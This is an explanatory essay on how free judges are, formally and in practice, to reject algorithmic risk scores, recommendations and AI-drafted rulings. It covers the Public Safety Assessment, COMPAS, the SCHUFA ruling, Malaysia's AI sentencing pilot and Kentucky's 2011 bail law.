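# Judges' freedom to reject algorithmic recommendations, and the constitutional guarantees it serves

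## Algorithmic recommendations and the constitutional duties of judges

An algorithmic recommendation is a course of action that a computer system suggests to a judge, such as release without money bail or a ten-month sentence. Criminal courts in the United States have used such recommendations for more than a decade, mainly in bail decisions, where a judge sets the terms on which a person may leave jail before trial. More recently, judges have begun to ask language models, which generate text, to summarize filings and draft rulings. Almost everywhere, the law allows judges to reject the computer's output. A decision that differs from the recommendation is called a deviation. Researchers and courts disagree about how free judges are to deviate in practice, and whether anyone benefits when they do.

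Computers can give judges three kinds of output. A risk score, or prediction, estimates how likely something is, such as a missed court date, without recommending a response. A recommended decision tells the judge what to do. A draft written by a language model can contain both, along with the reasons.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, criticizes the common habit of calling both predictions and recommendations "the algorithm". For Albright, a recommendation results from a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", and many different recommendations can fit the same prediction. Kentucky judges, for example, already had a risk level for each defendant when the state began, in June 2011, to recommend that they set no money bail if the level was low or moderate. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. A judge who has only a prediction can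 give it more or less weight but, strictly speaking, has no recommendation to deviate from.

### Nine facts about one defendant

The two parts are easy to see separately in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), because its owners publish every number in it. The PSA is a risk assessment instrument, a tool that turns facts about a defendant into a risk score. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy, developed it in 2013. In *Implementing the PSA*, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national project that now supports the tool's users, names four states that have adopted it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah), along with nearly 150 counties and cities, including Los Angeles County.

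The instrument estimates the chance of three events while a defendant is free before trial: a missed hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense. Researchers call such events pretrial misconduct. All nine factors concern the defendant's age, current charge or record. The instrument leaves out housing, employment and health, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019).

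The developers derived the weights from regressions on a dataset of 750,000 observations, according to Albright. The regressions estimated how strongly each factor was associated with each outcome, measured as an odds ratio, the number by which a factor multiplies the odds of the event. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, explains that the developers then rounded these ratios to the nearest whole number to make scoring easier.

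Police arrest Sam, an invented 21-year-old defendant, for stealing a bicycle. Sam already has a drug possession charge pending, has one misdemeanor conviction that led to no jail time, and missed one court hearing last year. The points below follow the official tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the factor does not count toward that score.

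| Factor | Sam | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offense (one point more if 20 or younger) | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge at arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
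| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing in past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing before that | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Score on the six-point scale** | | **4** | **5** | **2 (no flag)** |

(The table has ten rows because the official list treats "prior conviction of either kind" as a variant of the felony factor.) A conversion table turns the totals into scores from 1 to 6, with 6 the worst. For violence, the judge sees only whether there is a flag, which requires at least four points.

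The arithmetic is simple enough to check on paper. Three of Sam's seven points for a new arrest come from the pending charge, although no court has convicted Sam of it. If the prosecutor had dropped that charge before the bicycle theft, the new-arrest score would have been 3 instead of 5. If Sam were 23 and nothing else differed, the score would be 4.

In its rules for users, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) forbids local courts from altering the factors, the points or the scales. It also requires them to calculate the scores by computer and to report the three results separately.

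Sam scored 4 for missed hearings and 5 for new arrests. In the places where researchers built and tested the instrument, 73 percent of people with the first score came to court, and 55 percent of people with the second were not arrested again. These percentages are frequencies in a group. Tuolumne County (2024), in California, gives its judges a table of these same percentages, with a note that local data will replace them when available.

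### From the score to a recommendation

The recommendation to the judge about Sam comes from a second document, usually a grid with one score down the side, the other across the top, and a level of supervision in each box.

Tuolumne County's matrix puts Sam on level 3 of 4, which means reminders of court dates, a monthly check of criminal records, automated check-ins with pretrial staff, and any conditions the judge adds for the case. In neighboring Calaveras County, the Superior Court's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* shows the same 73 and 55 percent but puts Sam on level 2 of 3, with check-ins by phone. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) assigns Sam to the fourth of six steps, which means a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision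 Making Framework* (2015) shows that Arizona was stricter still. Arizona's framework added the two scores together, and Sam's total of nine is the lowest total for which it recommended maximum conditions, if the judge released the person at all.

The prediction is identical in all four places, but the recommendations differ because officials in each place made different choices. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* says that a local team, usually including judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and jail staff, decides what goes in every box. It tells the team to consider what supervision the county can pay for and to revisit the grid if the county's resources change. A county that loses half its pretrial staff might reasonably move Sam down a level, even though Sam would be no less likely to miss a hearing.

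A risk score estimates how likely Sam is to be arrested again, but not whether check-ins would prevent another arrest. A recommendation of monthly check-ins therefore also assumes that they would help. The guide reports mixed research on supervision before trial. Two studies found that it improved attendance most among people at moderate or higher risk. Studies of new arrests mostly found no benefit, although one found an effect only after at least 180 days.

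New Jersey's framework shows how much a recommendation can depend on policy rather than the score. Some charges, including murder, lead to "No Release Recommended" whatever the defendant's score. Others raise the recommendation by one level. If police had also found a handgun on Sam and charged unlawful possession, the framework would raise Sam's recommendation to release with home detention or electronic monitoring, although carrying a weapon is not one of the nine factors. The instrument's backers now oppose this design. *Responsible Use of the PSA*, published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, urges courts to drop automatic increases for serious charges and to remove detention recommendations from their grids. It also advises against coloring boxes orange or red, since the colors may alarm judges needlessly. Sam's box in New Jersey is light orange. State statute requires some of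 New Jersey's no-release recommendations, but these are still policy choices, made by the legislature instead of a committee.

Even the score involves some policy as well as prediction, because someone had to decide that four points make a violence flag and three do not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out more generally that no data can settle where "high risk" begins, since a lower threshold wrongly marks more people as dangerous and a higher one misses more who are. The difference between prediction and policy still matters in court. A lawyer can dispute a prediction with evidence about how often people like Sam miss hearings. A lawyer disputing a recommendation can also argue that the county has struck the wrong balance between Sam's liberty and the risk.

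### COMPAS

Much of the public argument has concerned another instrument, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed it to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders, and its use later spread to sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS at sentencing within limits. The ruling describes a report based on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The report shows the risk of new offenses as bars on a scale of one to ten, and separately assesses needs such as housing, employment and treatment for substance abuse.

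COMPAS differs from the PSA in three ways. First, the company treats the weights as a trade secret, so nobody outside it can add up a COMPAS score as the table above adds up Sam's PSA score. Second, according to the developer's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a score is a rank within a comparison group of offenders. It is not a probability. A person who scores 4 looks less risky than 60 percent of the group and more risky than 30 percent. The agency picks the group, so the same answers could produce a different score against a prison population than against people on probation. Third, no local grid like the PSA's converts a COMPAS risk score into a suggested sentence, so the judge has to decide how a score of 8 should affect the sentence.

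Accounts differ on how sophisticated COMPAS is. Albright describes a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a simple weighted sum. The second account is better supported, but it remains an inference because COMPAS's workings are secret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review also finds that most instruments in use rely on older statistical methods. The only working example of advanced machine learning they could find was a system at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most of what researchers know about judges and "AI" therefore concerns judges using short checklists, which is a reason for care when applying it to newer systems.

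### Drafts, and how many judges use AI

A language model's draft ruling can be harder for a judge to reject than a checklist score. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses AI to build case timelines and draft rulings, and the Los Angeles County Superior Court is piloting a tool named Learned Hand, according to *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026). A draft ruling on Sam's release would contain a recommendation to grant or refuse it, along with a selection of the facts and an argument for the result. A judge can reject a score of 5 by crossing out the number, but to reject a draft, the judge may have to work out which facts are missing, with no table of points to consult.

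The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the federal courts. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, including Rodriguez, surveyed a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Of the 112 who replied, just over 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work and 38.4 percent never had. Only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily.

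The headline number is less striking than it looks, because it counts judges who only occasionally run an AI-assisted search. The list of tools included the AI search functions in Westlaw and Lexis, the standard legal databases. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30 percent, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5 percent, so drafting and help with decisions must each be below 15.5 percent. The survey had 112 responses, only six of them from appeals judges. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, before allowing for the possibility that judges with strong views on AI were more likely to reply.

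In the same survey, one in three judges permitted AI in chambers, 20.4 percent formally prohibited it, and 24.1 percent had no official policy. Close to half said their court administration had offered no training.

State courts, which handle most American criminal cases, seemed slower to adopt AI in 2025. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports that 17 percent of the 443 state, county and municipal judges and court staff surveyed by the Thomson Reuters Institute said their court was using generative AI. That figure is not directly comparable with the federal one, because it concerns courts rather than individual judges. It is probably also out of date. The next edition of the survey, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), published in August, found that state courts were moving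 from deciding whether to adopt AI to the harder work of adopting it. Workloads help explain the pressure to do so. In the 2025 survey, 68 percent reported staff shortages, and 48 percent of court professionals said they lacked the time to get their work done.

The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on 13 hour-long interviews with judges in ten states, conducted in late 2025. All of the judges used generative AI, some to summarize long filings or draft written work, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Because these judges were early adopters, the interviews show how such judges use the technology but can't be used to estimate how many of them there are. All of these figures are from the United States.

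### Four guarantees

Whatever an algorithm recommends, the judge who signs the order has constitutional duties to the person before the court. Four of these duties bear on the judge's freedom to depart from the recommendation.

Equal treatment means that a court treats like cases alike and disadvantages nobody because of race, sex or a similar trait. It appears in the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment, Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, Articles 20 and 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and provisions such as Article 14 of India's constitution and section 9 of South Africa's. A judge who follows the grid for Sam and departs from it for someone with the same record should be able to point to a difference between the two cases.

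Due process guarantees a fair procedure, including notice of the material the court uses and a chance to answer it. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments protect it in the United States, as do sections 7 and 11(d) of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms in Canada. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects it as the right to a fair trial. For Sam, due process would mean at least learning that the pending charge counted for three points and being able to show that the record is wrong.

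The duty to give reasons requires a court to state the grounds for its decision so that the parties and higher courts can examine them. The US Constitution has no general clause imposing this duty, and American courts take it mostly from statutes and case law. Wisconsin's highest court, for example, treats it as an error to impose a sentence without explaining the reasoning behind it. By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights reads the duty into Article 6, and the constitutions of Italy, Belgium and Brazil state it explicitly.

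Judicial independence is a judge's freedom to decide a case without outside pressure from government, superiors, parties or suppliers. Article III of the US Constitution secures it for federal judges by protecting their tenure and pay, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an independent tribunal, and Article 97 of Germany's Basic Law makes judges subject only to the law. Suppliers are the newest of these sources of pressure. Neither the committee that picked the level in Sam's box nor the company that decides how COMPAS weighs an interview has to face the defendant.

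## What the freedom to deviate consists in

Judges have to face the defendant, and they can nearly always reject the computer's recommendation. People who know the same tool disagree about how much that power is worth. Courts in Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on Borneo, have used computer-recommended sentences since 2020. *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* (Liew) quotes the states' chief judge, Abang Iskandar bin Abang Hashim, who says that the recommendations do not bind and that the judge's discretion "has never been compromised". *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) quotes Hamid Ismail, a defense lawyer in Sabah, who says that the "AI acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept its answer without question.

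The chief judge and Ismail could both be right. The chief judge is describing formal freedom to deviate, the legal power to reject a recommendation. Ismail doubts that magistrates have effective freedom to deviate, which is that power together with enough information, time and security to use it. Effective freedom requires formal freedom, but a court can grant formal freedom alone just by writing "not binding" in the manual.

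Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that most rules do little more than that. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts from around the world that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. These texts rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms well. Green argues that most research suggests people cannot do so reliably, and that the rules therefore give agencies a false sense of security and shift the blame for a bad tool onto the person using it. This goes further than Ismail's complaint, since a judge with plenty of time and information might still be poor at spotting a tool's mistakes. The texts cover welfare offices and child protection as well as courts, and they predate the spread of AI-drafted rulings.

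### Albright's scale

A judge's freedom to deviate depends first on what the system shows the judge. Albright describes four settings, from the least to the most reliant on algorithms. The table applies them to Sam, the invented defendant with scores of 4 and 5, using Tuolumne County's grid. It adds a row for presumptive recommendations, which stand unless the judge gives a reason to depart from them.

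| Setting | What it would mean for Sam |
|---|---|
| 1. No algorithmic information | The judge sees the charge and the record, and decides |
| 2. Prediction only | The judge also sees the scores of 4 and 5 |
| 3. Prediction and recommendation | The judge also sees "level 3 supervision" |
| Between 3 and 4: presumptive recommendation | Sam gets level 3 unless the judge gives a reason for something else |
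| 4. Algorithm-based rule | Sam gets level 3 |

A presumptive recommendation can sit almost anywhere between settings 3 and 4. If any honest sentence will do as a reason, the judge is barely worse off than in setting 3. If the judge must pick from a short list of approved grounds and a higher court checks the choice, the system is close to a binding rule. (Sentencing guidelines raised the same problem long before risk scores did.)

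Albright points out that studies showing algorithms outperforming judges usually compare setting 1 with setting 4, although courts mostly work in settings 2 and 3. Judges have complete formal freedom in the first three settings and lose it only in the fourth. But the scale ranks systems by their design, so two courtrooms in setting 3 can still differ greatly in effective freedom. Setting 3 also includes systems in which a language model drafts the ruling.

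### What effective freedom needs

To be effectively free to deviate from an algorithmic recommendation, a judge plausibly needs to know that the recommendation exists and what it is based on, to have other information about the case, to have enough time, and to face no penalty for deviating. Each of these conditions needs qualification.

Knowing what went into a recommendation lets the judge see what was left out. Suppose a defendant started a steady job last month. The Public Safety Assessment ignores employment, so a judge who knows its nine factors can treat the job as new information, while one who doesn't may assume that the score already reflects it. The judge needs to know roughly what went in but doesn't need to understand every calculation, just as a judge can reject a doctor's opinion without medical training. If the recommendation never reaches the judge in any form, not knowing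 about it does no harm.

The freedom to deviate from an algorithmic recommendation requires knowing that there is one. This condition is hard to apply when a law clerk asks a language model for a draft and hands it to the judge as the clerk's own. The judge has the formal power to reject the draft and may often do so. But a judge who trusts the clerk will assume that someone read the file, and will check the reasoning more closely than whether the cited cases exist. The judge is free to disagree with the clerk but doesn't know there is a machine's recommendation to assess. Telling the judge where the draft came from would restore the missing freedom, even if the draft stayed the same.

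Only some deviations require information beyond the tool's score. A judge who thinks check-ins waste money can reject level 3 for Sam, and for everyone else on level 3, knowing only Sam's score, because the disagreement is with the county's policy. To deviate because of something about Sam, the judge needs a source other than the tool, usually Sam, the lawyers or the file.

The time a judge needs depends on the case. Some cases are clear within a minute, and Albright notes that judges make bail decisions in minutes anyway. But courts often buy these tools to save time. In Liew's interview, Abang Iskandar says that a judge needs at least an hour to read the past cases lawyers submit, while the system needs a few minutes. This helps a busy court, but a judge might have noticed during that hour of reading that the present case was unusual.

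The last condition is too strong, since every decision a judge makes carries some burden. An appeal court may reverse a deviation because it was wrong, and a rule may require a written reason. Neither seems to make a judge unfree, though losing a promotion or getting a bad performance review for deviating too often would. An intermediate case is a burden that nobody imposes on purpose. Albright's explanation for the behavior of Kentucky's bail judges is that following a recommendation shields them from some of the blame when a released defendant goes on to offend, while a judge who deviates bears all of it. A workable version of the condition is that nobody should penalize a judge merely for deviating. This still leaves the judge exposed to public blame, so effective freedom is a matter of degree.

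### Why the deviation rate proves so little

The number of times a judge deviates from the tool does not reliably show how independent the judge is. A judge who follows it in 100 cases out of 100 may still be exercising independent judgment, and one who departs from it in 30 may not be.

A judge who reads every file, listens to both lawyers and forms a view loses no freedom if the recommendation then matches that view 100 times in a row. The tool may be good, the cases may be easy, or the judge may have helped to write the grid. The judge's freedom depends on what he or she would have done if the hundredth defendant had been different.

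A second judge signs all 100 recommendations without reading them or opening the files. The defendants might as well be in setting 4. Whether this judge had effective freedom depends on why the files went unopened. If the judge had full files and time to read them, the freedom existed, and not using it was a failure of duty. But if the schedule allowed only 90 seconds per case, the judge never had that freedom, and whoever set the schedule is at fault. In *AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Cofone (2021) observes that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, blurs the line between using AI and being replaced by it, but insists that a human who neglects the role is still the one deciding. That seems right as a statement about responsibility, though it does little for the defendants.

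The freedom to deviate has no value apart from the reasons a judge uses it for. Suppose the recommendation is unsuitable in 10 of 100 cases, for reasons that a careful reader of the file would find. A careful judge departs from it in those ten. A judge who rolls a ten-sided die and deviates whenever it lands on 1 meets every condition for effective freedom, and will also deviate in about ten cases. On average, however, only one of those cases will call for it, and the other nine defendants will lose a suitable decision for no reason.

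Better evidence than the deviation rate would show whether judges' decisions respond to facts that the tool leaves out. If a judge deviates more often for defendants with new jobs, or for those whose lawyers have found an error in the record, that is evidence that the judge is reading the files. Researchers can also give judges the same invented case twice, changing one such fact. The deviation rate is still useful as a warning. A rate of zero over thousands of varied cases would be a good reason to check whether the schedule gives judges enough time to review each one.

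### The SCHUFA ruling

A similar problem arose in European data protection law over a refused loan. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells banks and other firms scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A woman called OQ in the court papers was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked to see her data. SCHUFA told her her score and, in broad terms, how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

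Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score.

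The CJEU found that SCHUFA's score met all three conditions in Article 22. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The score affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally did not know how the score worked.

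On Albright's scale, SCHUFA supplied only a prediction (setting 2), but the way banks habitually used it brought it close to setting 4. The ruling matters to the argument about judges mainly because it shows that a decision may have been made earlier, even when the person at the last step is formally free to decide otherwise.

It is much less clear that the ruling applies to judges directly. The GDPR covers civil courts, but criminal courts in the EU mostly fall under the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 of that directive contains a similar rule, which this case did not interpret. The EU AI Act has its own rules for tools used in courts. None of this binds courts in the United States or Malaysia.

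The facts may also differ. A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how often low scores led to refusals. Someone challenging a court's risk scores would need comparable evidence, but frequent agreement alone should not be enough. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may have little else to go on, whereas a judge has heard two lawyers and may have independently reasoned to the same result, in which case the score did not determine the outcome. Finding out whether the score influenced judges would require a comparison with similar cases decided without it.

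However, the finding concerned only low scores, a useful distinction because an overall deviation rate can hide differences between risk groups. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, follows the tool's recommendation to detain all 20 whom it rates high-risk, and deviates for 24 of the other 80. The overall deviation rate is 24 percent, but the rate for the 20 high-risk defendants is zero.

The worry about a gap in protection also applies to COMPAS, whose weights are secret like SCHUFA's, but not to the Public Safety Assessment, whose point values are public.

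Even a successful challenge would not automatically make a judge freer. Under the ruling, a score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as a national law that authorizes it with suitable safeguards. The CJEU requires these safeguards to include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision. In a courtroom, the person intervening would most obviously be the judge, so the safeguard would work only if the judge were effectively free to deviate from the score.

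### The sentencing of Denis Modili

Ismail's doubts about magistrates came from experience. Two of his clients appeared before magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, on February 19, 2020, the day Malaysian courts first used AI in sentencing. According to Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020), the system used the courts' cases from 2014 to 2019 and covered two offenses, drug possession and rape. Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the Sarawak state government, developed it with the judiciary.

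The first client, Christopher Divingson Moinol, pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine. The system recommended nine months in jail, which Kakayun imposed. The second, Denis Modili, pleaded guilty to possessing 0.01 grams. The system recommended ten months, Ismail asked for less than five, and Kakayun imposed twelve, to run alongside an eight-month sentence he was already serving for using drugs.

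Ismail objected before sentencing. According to Malay Mail, he argued that the court should consider only the material presented in it, and that using the system breached two articles of Malaysia's constitution. Under Article 5(1), nobody may lose their liberty "save in accordance with law", and Article 8(1) guarantees equality before the law. He accepted that the magistrate could ignore the recommendation but feared that it would influence her anyway. According to a New Straits Times report reposted by the AI Incident Database, Kakayun replied that the system would help the court to decide, and went ahead. David Wong, then chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak, told reporters that nobody would know whether the tool was constitutional until someone tested it in court.

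*Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia* (Sanghvi, See and colleagues, 2022) records that the High Court reduced the sentence on appeal without giving a reason. The constitutional objections are therefore still open, and it is impossible to tell whether the High Court thought Kakayun had been wrong to exceed the recommendation or thought the recommended ten months was too long as well.

Chandran writes that the judge followed the tool in the case Ismail appealed. But the report from the day of the hearing says the judge did not, and so does the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026), which cites the published decision. Ismail represented both men, which may explain the confusion.

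Kakayun seems to have had considerable effective freedom under the four conditions. She knew about the recommendations because the court displayed them on its computers and a huge screen, according to The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders*. She also had Ismail's arguments. Nobody reported that anyone threatened her with a penalty, although Malaysia's chief justice and Wong were both watching the tool's debut, which might have discouraged a more timid magistrate from deviating.

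How much she could know about the basis of the recommendations is less clear. Moinol had sixteen times as much of the drug as Modili, yet the system recommended a sentence one month shorter for him. Modili's other drug case might explain the difference, if the system counted it. Liew's list of the personal factors the system considers includes past acquittals but not convictions, while the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice says that the version later introduced in Peninsular Malaysia uses a defendant's criminal record. A magistrate who is unsure whether the ten months already reflect a man's record cannot know whether adding time for it would punish him twice.

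Kakayun said the extra two months were meant to send "a clear message" to actual and would-be offenders. That reason concerns drug policy more than Modili's own circumstances. The freedom to deviate belongs to the judge, so defendants may benefit from it or, as Modili did, get a longer sentence.

The deviation also does not rule out that the recommendation influenced the sentence, as Ismail had feared. Without the figure of ten months on the screen, Kakayun might have started from Ismail's five and ended at seven, or she might have reached twelve regardless.

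Magistrates elsewhere have continued to deviate from the system's recommendations. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that in a 2021 assault case in Kuala Lumpur, the system proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800. According to Chandran, the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, found that judges in the Sabah and Sarawak pilot followed the recommendation in only a third of cases. Some gave lower sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave higher ones as a deterrent. If magistrates in general treated the system as a senior judge, they would probably have followed it more often, but the finding doesn't show whether young magistrates treat it that way. In December 2025, Malaysia's chief justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, said that courts in the two states were still using AI for sentencing and repeated that judges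 were "not bound" by its suggestions, Malay Mail (2025) reported.

The High Court in Sandakan, also in Sabah, heard the opposite kind of case in 2025. A man convicted of possessing 0.07 grams of methamphetamine had received exactly the ten months that the system recommended, and he appealed the sentence as excessive. The court upheld it because the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. The court was right to examine the magistrate's reasoning rather than whether the sentence matched the recommendation. However, a magistrate who had simply copied the recommendation could have cited the same principles afterwards.

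## How judges respond to recommendations, and why

Researchers can rarely tell from a judge's ruling whether the recommendation influenced it, so they usually begin by counting how often the two agree. The rates vary widely. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, followed the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation 70 percent of the time. Malaysian judges in the Sabah and Sarawak pilot followed theirs in only a third of cases. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan 2024) cites a national survey of American judges in which 79 percent said they always or often decide in line with the recommendation, but only 63 percent said they always or often agree with the scores. At least 16 percent therefore reported often following the tool without often agreeing with its scores.

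Agreement rates can't explain that gap, because a judge may agree with a tool without being influenced by it. To measure the influence, researchers need to compare similar cases in which judges had the same prediction but only some received a recommendation. A 2011 change to Kentucky's bail law made this comparison possible.

### Kentucky's bail experiment

Before Kentucky adopted the Public Safety Assessment, it used its own instrument, which had twelve yes-or-no questions and a maximum of 24 points. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the list. A pending case added seven points, far more than anything else. Sam, the invented bicycle thief, would get seven points for the pending drug charge, two for the misdemeanor conviction and two for the missed hearing. If court staff found no history of drug abuse, Sam's total would be 11 with address and income both verified, and 14 with neither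 verified.

Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the score, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

On June 8, 2011, a new state law began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants. Sam would therefore get a recommendation of release without money bail with a verified address and income, but no recommendation without them. This was the weakest kind of presumptive recommendation, because a judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason. Albright notes that a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough.

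These short calls can decide whether a defendant stays in jail. McKay describes Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

The legislature was asking judges to set money bail much less often. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had set no money bail in only 32 percent of all cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off that matched judges' existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14.

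Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 and estimated the effect of the recommendation in two ways. The first, called differences-in-differences, compares the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, who never got a recommendation. Anything else that made all of Kentucky's judges more lenient that summer would have affected the high-risk group too. The share of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent, or about 50 percent. It rose at every score from 0 to 13.

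The other method compares defendants on either side of the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is much like a defendant with 14, but only the first got the recommendation. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Some of that gap had other causes. The judge heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Since only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, that is a rise of about 40 percent.

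The same law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had been optional, so in some calls the judge may have been hearing a new prediction as well as a new recommendation. Albright estimated how many by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label shifted decisions there by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which implies that judges were already using the level in about 80 percent of cases. In the other 20 percent, the newly heard label could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points at the upper cut-off. The recommendation alone therefore raised the rate of lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent.

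That range holds only if judges who had not been hearing the levels would react to them like those who had. The "before" figures are also noisier than the "after" figures because they come from less than three months of cases.

Albright's last check is simpler and needs no such assumption. It covers people facing misdemeanor charges who had no points, about 7 percent of cases. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, so they learned nothing new from the recommendation. Even so, it raised the share of decisions without money bail by 14 to 15 percentage points, from a base of 66 percent.

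Even so, Kentucky's judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it (a base of 31 percent plus 15 points is 46 percent). Anyone looking only at this deviation rate would have concluded that judges were ignoring the recommendation.

### Sharing the blame

Albright's explanation starts from a lopsided risk. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If a judge sets bail that a harmless person can't pay, nobody ever learns that the person was harmless. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

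A judge has reason to set bail when the chance that bail keeps the defendant in jail, multiplied by the burden on the judge of jailing someone, is less than the chance of misconduct after release, multiplied by the blame the judge would receive for it.

Suppose a judge thinks that bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping Sam in jail, at a cost of 3 on some private scale, and that Sam has a 20 percent chance of misconduct, with blame of 10. The left side is 1.5 and the right side is 2, so the judge sets money bail. Now the legislature recommends release. Sam is exactly as risky as before, but the judge can point to the legislature if things go wrong, and the blame falls to 7. The right side drops to 1.4, and Sam goes home. (The numbers are invented, but the inequality is Albright's.)

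If recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, the Kentucky law should have changed almost nothing, because most judges already knew the risk levels. The results count heavily against that theory, but they are weaker evidence that judges were trying to avoid blame. The court data don't show what judges feared or what the officer said on the phone. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came in a statute and they thought they owed the legislature some deference. Some may have wanted to avoid giving a reason, even if two words would do. Albright's evidence about blame itself is anecdotal, such as reports that New York judges told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

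Elections provide a better test, since they change how closely the public watches a judge without changing the tool. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly afterward, their decisions returned to normal. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so following the recommendations more often did little for public safety.

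This fits the blame theory well, because releasing a high-risk defendant against the tool's advice is the decision an election opponent would most want to use in a campaign advertisement. It also fits a simpler explanation, that judges become harsher before elections and high-risk defendants are the easiest to treat harshly. Either way, the same judge with the same tool deviated less when deviating was riskier for the judge's career. In the previous section's terms, the judge's effective freedom shrank even though the formal freedom stayed the same.

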